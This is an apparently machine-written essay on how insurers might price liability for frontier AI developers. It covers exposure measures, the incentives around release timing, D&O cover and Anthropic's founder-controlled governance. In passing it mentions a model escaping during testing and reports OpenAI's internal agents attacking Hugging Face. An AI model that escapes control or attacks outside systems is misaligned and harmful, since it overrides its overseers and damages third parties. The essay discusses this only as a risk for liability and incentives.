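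Nobody has measured how the risk from frontier AI changes with the number of users, and the relationship probably differs between dangers. Twice as many users might include twice as many criminals looking for help with an attack. But a model that escapes during a test could do the same damage whether the company has a thousand customers or a billion.

### What insurers charge AI companies for

In *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve writes that standard technology errors and omissions premiums depend on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, even when the insurer adds wording about AI. Insurers thus price an AI product much as they would payroll software. At-Bay, for example, asks customers for their revenue in the last financial year and their number of employees on its *Technology and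 Cyber Renewal Application* (2026).

Some specialists ask about the AI itself. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo told S&P Global that his company can quote a price within an hour, based on a customer's model provider, its uses for the model, and general facts about its business. Cowbell's *AI and Insurance* announces new rating factors for autonomy, governance and observability, meaning how well a business can see what its AI is doing. These factors describe the kind of AI a business uses, but an insurer would also need to know how much the business uses it.

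*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls revenue and company size "crude" measures of exposure. A firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise its own documents is much less exposed than a firm of the same size that runs many AI customer service agents. Trout and colleagues would prefer to count API calls, which are requests that other software sends to a model, or tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The model's supplier could report these counts to the insurer. The report's contributors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, although they did not all endorse every claim in it.

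Each possible measure has gaps.

| Measure | What an insurer could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | How much the developer sells | Free users, and extra use after a price cut |
| Users | How many people might misuse the model | How much each of them uses it |
| Tokens | How much work the model does | Whether the work is summarising a memo or moving money |
| Agent hours | How long agents spend working | How much faster agents can do in an hour |
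| Permissions | How much damage one action could do | How often the agent acts |
| Model releases | How often customers face new, unfamiliar faults | How many people use each model |

If a developer halves its price and customers respond by using the model twice as much, its revenue stays the same. An insurer could detect the extra use by counting tokens, but it would still need to know what the agents have permission to do.

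In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) price each task separately by combining a log of the agent's actions, the type of task and the value of what the agent could damage. On simulated customers, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. A flat price per product would have overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000–20,000 a task and undercharged some financial businesses by up to $55,000. However, they calculated the losses from their own rules, with no insurance claims to check them against, so the test favoured their method, which used the same rules.

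Xu and colleagues also say that their approach works only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions. It might suit a business that uses an agent to pay invoices, but a frontier developer sells general-purpose models for almost any job. The actuary James Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that insurers have not yet settled how to price agents, whose behaviour is unpredictable and whose records are often sparse.

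Policies limited to a declared model and use give insurers some control over new activity. Bloomberg Law advises buyers to check whether a policy covers more capable systems that they might deploy before it expires. If it doesn't, a developer has to go back to the insurer before releasing a new model, or release it without cover. This gives the insurer a chance to charge more. But unless the declaration also limits the number of users, the developer can expand the declared model's use without paying a higher premium.

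### Releasing a model sooner

A developer that shortens its testing takes less care and also increases its activity, because the model spends longer on sale. Suppose all the developer's risk comes from one new model. The developer can test the model for the first three months of the policy year and sell it for the other nine, or skip testing and sell it for all twelve. Over a full year on sale, a tested model has a 5% chance of causing the $1,000m accident, and an untested one has an 8% chance.

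Expected harm for the year is $37.5m if the developer tests the model first and $80m if it releases the model at once. The extra three months on sale would add $12.5m even for a tested model, and skipping the tests adds the other $30m.

Suppose the insurer bases the premium on this year's revenue, at the right rate for a tested model. A developer that releases early sells the model for a third longer, so its premium rises by a third, from $37.5m to $50m. The increase covers the longer time on sale but not the added risk from the missing tests. An insurer that used last year's revenue would charge nothing extra for either.

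A developer can also deploy faster by replacing its models more often. If it releases four models a year instead of two, it may keep the same customers and revenue, but new faults have twice as many chances to reach those customers.

An insurer could charge for each release and reduce the charge if the developer tested for longer. In the example, it would need to add $30m for an untested release. To set that figure, it would have to know how much testing reduces the risk of a catastrophe, and it has no claims data on this. It would also have to define a release, because otherwise a developer could avoid the charge by calling a new model an update.

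Some policies already give a company a reason not to launch a model before it buys cover. Relm Insurance's *Tech E&O for AI Products* explains that these policies have a retroactive date and do not cover work the customer did before it. A company that launches a model in January and buys a policy in June with a June retroactive date may have no cover for claims about the January launch. But the retroactive date gives a company that already has a policy no reason to deploy more slowly.

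### Models that developers use themselves

A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. An insurer that based premiums on sales and public releases would collect nothing for this internal use. Internal use can still harm outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits over users' misuse, but would leave them liable if a model they were using internally escaped and harmed other people.

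Trout and colleagues propose that underwriters ask whether a business uses its AI internally or with customers. Internal use is often safer for an ordinary business because outsiders can't reach the system. But a frontier developer's internal models may be its newest and least understood, and its staff may give them broad permissions.

An insurer could count internal tokens or agent actions instead. Anthropic's internal monitor already checks such actions. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get usage figures from the customer's model provider, but a frontier developer is its own provider, so the insurer would lose that independent source. An auditor would have to check the developer's figures, perhaps by comparing them with its computing logs, since a model needs computing power whether or not anyone pays to use it.

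## Do liability costs reach the people who decide on safety?

The worked example treats a developer as one decision-maker that weighs $20m of safety work against $50m of expected harm. In a real company, an executive sets the safety budget, a product manager picks the release date, and a researcher decides whether to spend a week on an odd test result. None of them pays the company's damages or its insurance premium. Liability changes what they do only if it affects their pay, budget, shares or job.

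### Who feels a $1,000m loss?

According to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading, which valued the company at around $2tn. That implies about 18 billion shares, so a $1bn judgment would cost shareholders about 6 cents a share. Investors might not notice a loss that small, given that the opening price was $28.50 above the price Anthropic had set the day before.

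The seven founders who control most of the votes each own between 241 million and 245 million shares, including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The table estimates how much of an uninsured loss they and two hypothetical employees would bear, assuming that the total value of the shares falls by exactly what the accident costs the company. The last column shows each person's portion of the $30m a year that an uninsured developer saves on average by doing standard safety work.

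| Who | Value of shares | Part of a $1,000m judgment | Part of the $30m yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven founders | $190bn | $95m | $2.8m |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | $27bn | $14m | $410,000 |
| Employee with $5m of shares | $5m | $2,500 | $75 |
| Employee with no shares | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who owns 1.4% of the company bears only 1.4% of the damages, but also gets only 1.4% of the money it saves by skipping safety work. Even a small stake therefore gives them a financial reason to do the work. That reason can be outweighed when being careful brings the employee a loss that other shareholders don't share. If the employee with $5m of shares would lose a $50,000 bonus by delaying a release, $75 a year is too little to justify the delay.

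Shareholders also profit from growth, and at Anthropic's size those profits are far larger than most liabilities. An early release that raised the company's value by 0.1% would be worth $2bn to shareholders, twice the cost of the accident. If the gain came from winning a rival's customers, the founders would still profit, even though much of it would not be a gain to society.

Equity is better at deterring the very worst accidents. An accident that destroyed the company would cost Amodei about $27bn at the opening price, and no insurance policy on the market would cover that loss. So founders have a strong financial reason to avoid ruining Anthropic, but a very weak one to avoid a $1bn accident that it could easily pay for.

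Premiums affect staff through their budgets, if at all. Suppose a manager at a fully insured developer skips $20m of standard safety work, and the insurer notices and raises the premium from $50m to $100m. The finance department pays the extra $50m, while the manager's budget still has the $20m. The company could correct this by charging the extra $50m to the manager's budget, but it would first have to find out whose decision raised the premium.

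Insurance replaces a large, uncertain loss with a smaller annual bill, which an executive may find harder to ignore. Trout cites research suggesting that people sometimes treat very small probabilities as zero, and he says studies of managers have found similar biases inside firms.

A developer may have to pay damages after the people responsible have left. In the worked example, the chance of an accident is 10% a year with no safety work, so a manager who skips the work and leaves after two years has an 81% chance of leaving before an accident. Trout says a large body of sociological research finds that managers often resist safety spending when it conflicts with profits. He accepts that this does not prove they spend too little, since some safety work costs more than it is worth. But he quotes the scholar Downer, who thinks organisations and their staff work to time frames badly suited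 to managing danger.

A large award could even reduce the safety budget. Trout cites studies in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. Those companies also differed from more profitable ones in other ways, so the low margins may not have been the cause. The concern applies more to a startup that might be short of cash after paying a large judgment than to Anthropic, which has plenty.

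### When is it enough to make the company pay?

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, ask whether the state needs to punish employees responsible for harm when their company is already liable. A liable company has its own reason to discipline careless staff, so punishment by the state helps only if the company cannot discipline them enough.

Suppose an engineer can run a final check on a model. The check would cost her $100,000 in extra effort and a lost bonus, and skipping it would raise the chance of the $1,000m accident by five percentage points. If the company can see whether she ran the check, liability on the company is enough, because the company can get her to run it by setting a penalty of just over $100,000 for skipping it.

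If the company finds out only when an accident happens, it has to threaten her with a loss of more than $2m, because neglecting safety raises her chance of suffering that loss by only 5 percentage points. If all she has to lose is her job and unvested shares, worth $1m to her, the company can't deter her, and raising the damages it pays would not help.

Like the insurer, the company cannot fully observe the effort of the person who decides on safety. It can read her messages and ask her colleagues, so it should know more than an insurer does, but it may still not know whether she carefully investigated a strange result.

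The company could give her more to lose by holding back $2m of her pay for several years and cancelling it if an accident happened. She would probably want extra pay for accepting that, because even if she ran every check, a 5% chance of an accident would cost her $100,000 a year on average, and the accident might be someone else's fault. Deferred pay also works badly if she can leave for a rival that replaces whatever she forfeits.

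The state can go further by taking an employee's savings or sending her to prison. Open Casebook notes that prison can deter people beyond the point where damages exhaust their wealth. A corporation can't go to prison, but American federal law already holds officers and employees individually liable for crimes they commit or help others commit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*. These rules apply only to crimes, however, and releasing a model too early is not necessarily a crime.

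Severe personal penalties can also make people too cautious. An engineer gets little of the benefit from a useful model, so she may refuse to approve anything if a mistake could send her to prison. Damages against the company are less likely to make it too cautious, provided they equal the harm, because the company also earns the revenue from the model.

### Insurance for directors and officers

Executives can insure against personal liability too. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers liability for wrongful acts by a company's leaders in running the business. If an accident reduced a developer's value, for example, shareholders might sue its directors for ignoring or concealing the danger. D&O policies usually pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, according to Help Net Security's interview with the lawyer David Halbreich.

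In theory, full cover is harmless if the people responsible for taking care pay a premium that reflects how much care they take, but the company normally buys the policy for its directors. Suppose a board could order a $1m investigation that would reduce expected claims against its directors by $3m. An insurer that observed the investigation could lower the premium by $3m. The company would come out $2m ahead, but the directors would save almost nothing because they pay neither the claims nor the premium. Even if the insurer were fully informed and charged a fair price, the insurance would give the directors a reason to act only if they owned shares in the company or it rewarded them for the lower premium.

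Insurers could instead supervise directors. The legal scholars Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the D&O market and found that insurers seldom monitor how their customers are governed. This suggests that a D&O insurer probably wouldn't check whether an AI company's board takes warnings seriously. Like Rappaport's police interviews, these interviews are better evidence about insurers than about the people they insure. Directors might still be careful without an insurer watching them, out of conscience or to protect their reputations.

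A convincing study of how much D&O cover changes companies' conduct would need a change in cover that the companies did not choose, as happened with petrol tanks in Michigan. Comparing heavily and lightly insured companies would not be enough, because directors who expect lawsuits have the most reason to buy high limits, and big companies attract bigger lawsuits.

A policy's terms determine which directors could still have to pay liability costs themselves. Halbreich advises AI companies to negotiate wording under which a false statement in the application removes cover only from the people responsible for it, and from the company only if certain named people knew it was false. He also recommends terms that rule out cancelling everyone's cover over such a statement.

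This wording puts the loss on whoever lied, where it does the most good, and protects an honest director who was misled. But if the company's cover depends on what a few named people know, the company has a reason to keep bad news from them.

Directors can also lose cover for reasons unrelated to care. After a merger, one policy may exclude any claim that involves conduct after the merger, while its replacement excludes any claim that involves conduct before it, so neither may cover a claim that involves both. Such a gap does not deter anyone if nobody has noticed it, but AI exclusions might, because directors would know about them in advance. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* advises companies to watch for new AI exclusions that could narrow their D&O and other cover.

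Directors and officers (D&O) insurance mainly covers the people at the top of a company. The risk of a lawsuit against the board affects a researcher who ignores an odd result only if the board responds to that risk.

### Who controls Anthropic?

A public company's shareholders bear its losses and can in principle replace managers whose carelessness costs them money. At Anthropic they mostly can't, because the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of some directors. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The special share carries no right to profits, so the founders' financial interest comes from their ordinary shares, roughly 9% of the company.

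The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, elects most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic describes the trustees in its filing as "financially disinterested". The company is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, reports that Anthropic warned voting shareholders in the filing that they may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

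This structure weakens the effect of liability, partly on purpose. A $1bn judgment would not cost a disinterested trustee anything, and the shareholders who did pay could not vote the managers out. But those shareholders also cannot force Anthropic to release a model it thinks is dangerous. Outsiders should welcome that if investors would otherwise press harder for speed than for caution. That seems the likelier case, because a 0.1% change in the company's value is worth $2bn.

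Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. Employees get special voting shares for this purpose, almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Those with the most votes have therefore given away some of the wealth that an accident would put at risk, although they presumably still care how much their charities receive. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

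Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires members of the nominating committee to be independent, but it exempts companies under this kind of control.

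Founder control could last a long time. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that it starts to expire only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, and that a 450-day transition follows.

For now, much depends on what the founders want. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic was less willing than this to slow down alone. By his account, the company says in it that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI. Founders who believe that could be sincere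 about safety and still find a long delay very hard to accept.

Someone with $27bn may also care more about being right about AI, or about winning, than about another $14m. That fits Trout's guess that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had more to lose. OpenAI is still private, so it has not had to publish a comparable account of who holds its shares and votes.

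### Reaching executives personally

Anthropic says in its filing that people could sue it over harm its models cause. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups, without waiting for an accident, is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Damages against the companies would affect executives only through their shares, pay and careers. A judgment against an executive personally would affect them more directly, unless the company or a directors and officers (D&O) insurer paid it.

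The voluntary White House accord might make such claims easier to bring, because it also calls for a board committee. A committee that receives safety reports leaves a record of what its members knew and when, which would make it harder for directors to argue in a later lawsuit that nobody had told them.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurance could help make the accord effective. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, he wrote on social media that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety issue reported under the accord to deny directors' and officers' (D&O) cover. The executives would then have to pay for their own defence and any damages, or persuade the company to pay.

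The idea relies on contractible evidence, since a court can check who received a dated report. It also puts the loss on a person who knew about the danger and could have acted, which a higher premium for the company does not do.

But personal liability may stop staff from reporting problems, or give executives a reason to stop them. Suppose an employee finds a fault that adds five percentage points to the chance of an accident. If an executive leaves the fault unrepaired and an accident follows, the executive has to pay $10m personally, but only if there was a written report. The report therefore raises the executive's expected loss by $500,000. The executive can avoid that by repairing the fault, or by making it clear beforehand that nobody should put such things in writing. Discouraging the report may be cheaper, and it makes the company less likely to find the fault.

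Lawyers already discourage written reports after cyberattacks, and OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October may have made staff at AI companies more nervous about speaking up.

If an executive could lose cover merely because someone had reported a safety problem, silence would protect everyone involved but endanger the public. An insurer could instead refuse to pay only when the executive had ignored a warning or punished someone for giving it. It could also require a channel through which staff can reach the board or an outside evaluator without their manager's approval, as METR's arrangement at Anthropic partly allows. An executive who suppressed a report would then risk more than one who received it and fixed the problem.

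Halbreich similarly suggests that a risk manager who signs an insurance application should promise only what they know, and that the insurer may in return want to ask how problems get reported to the risk manager. The answer would show the insurer whether bad news travels upwards in the company. The insurer should be careful about judging a company by the number of reports, because one where staff raise fifty concerns a year may be safer than one where they raise none. Checking whether the board answered each serious warning before the model's release would be more useful. A court could verify that too, although it would take an expert to judge whether the board's answer was good.
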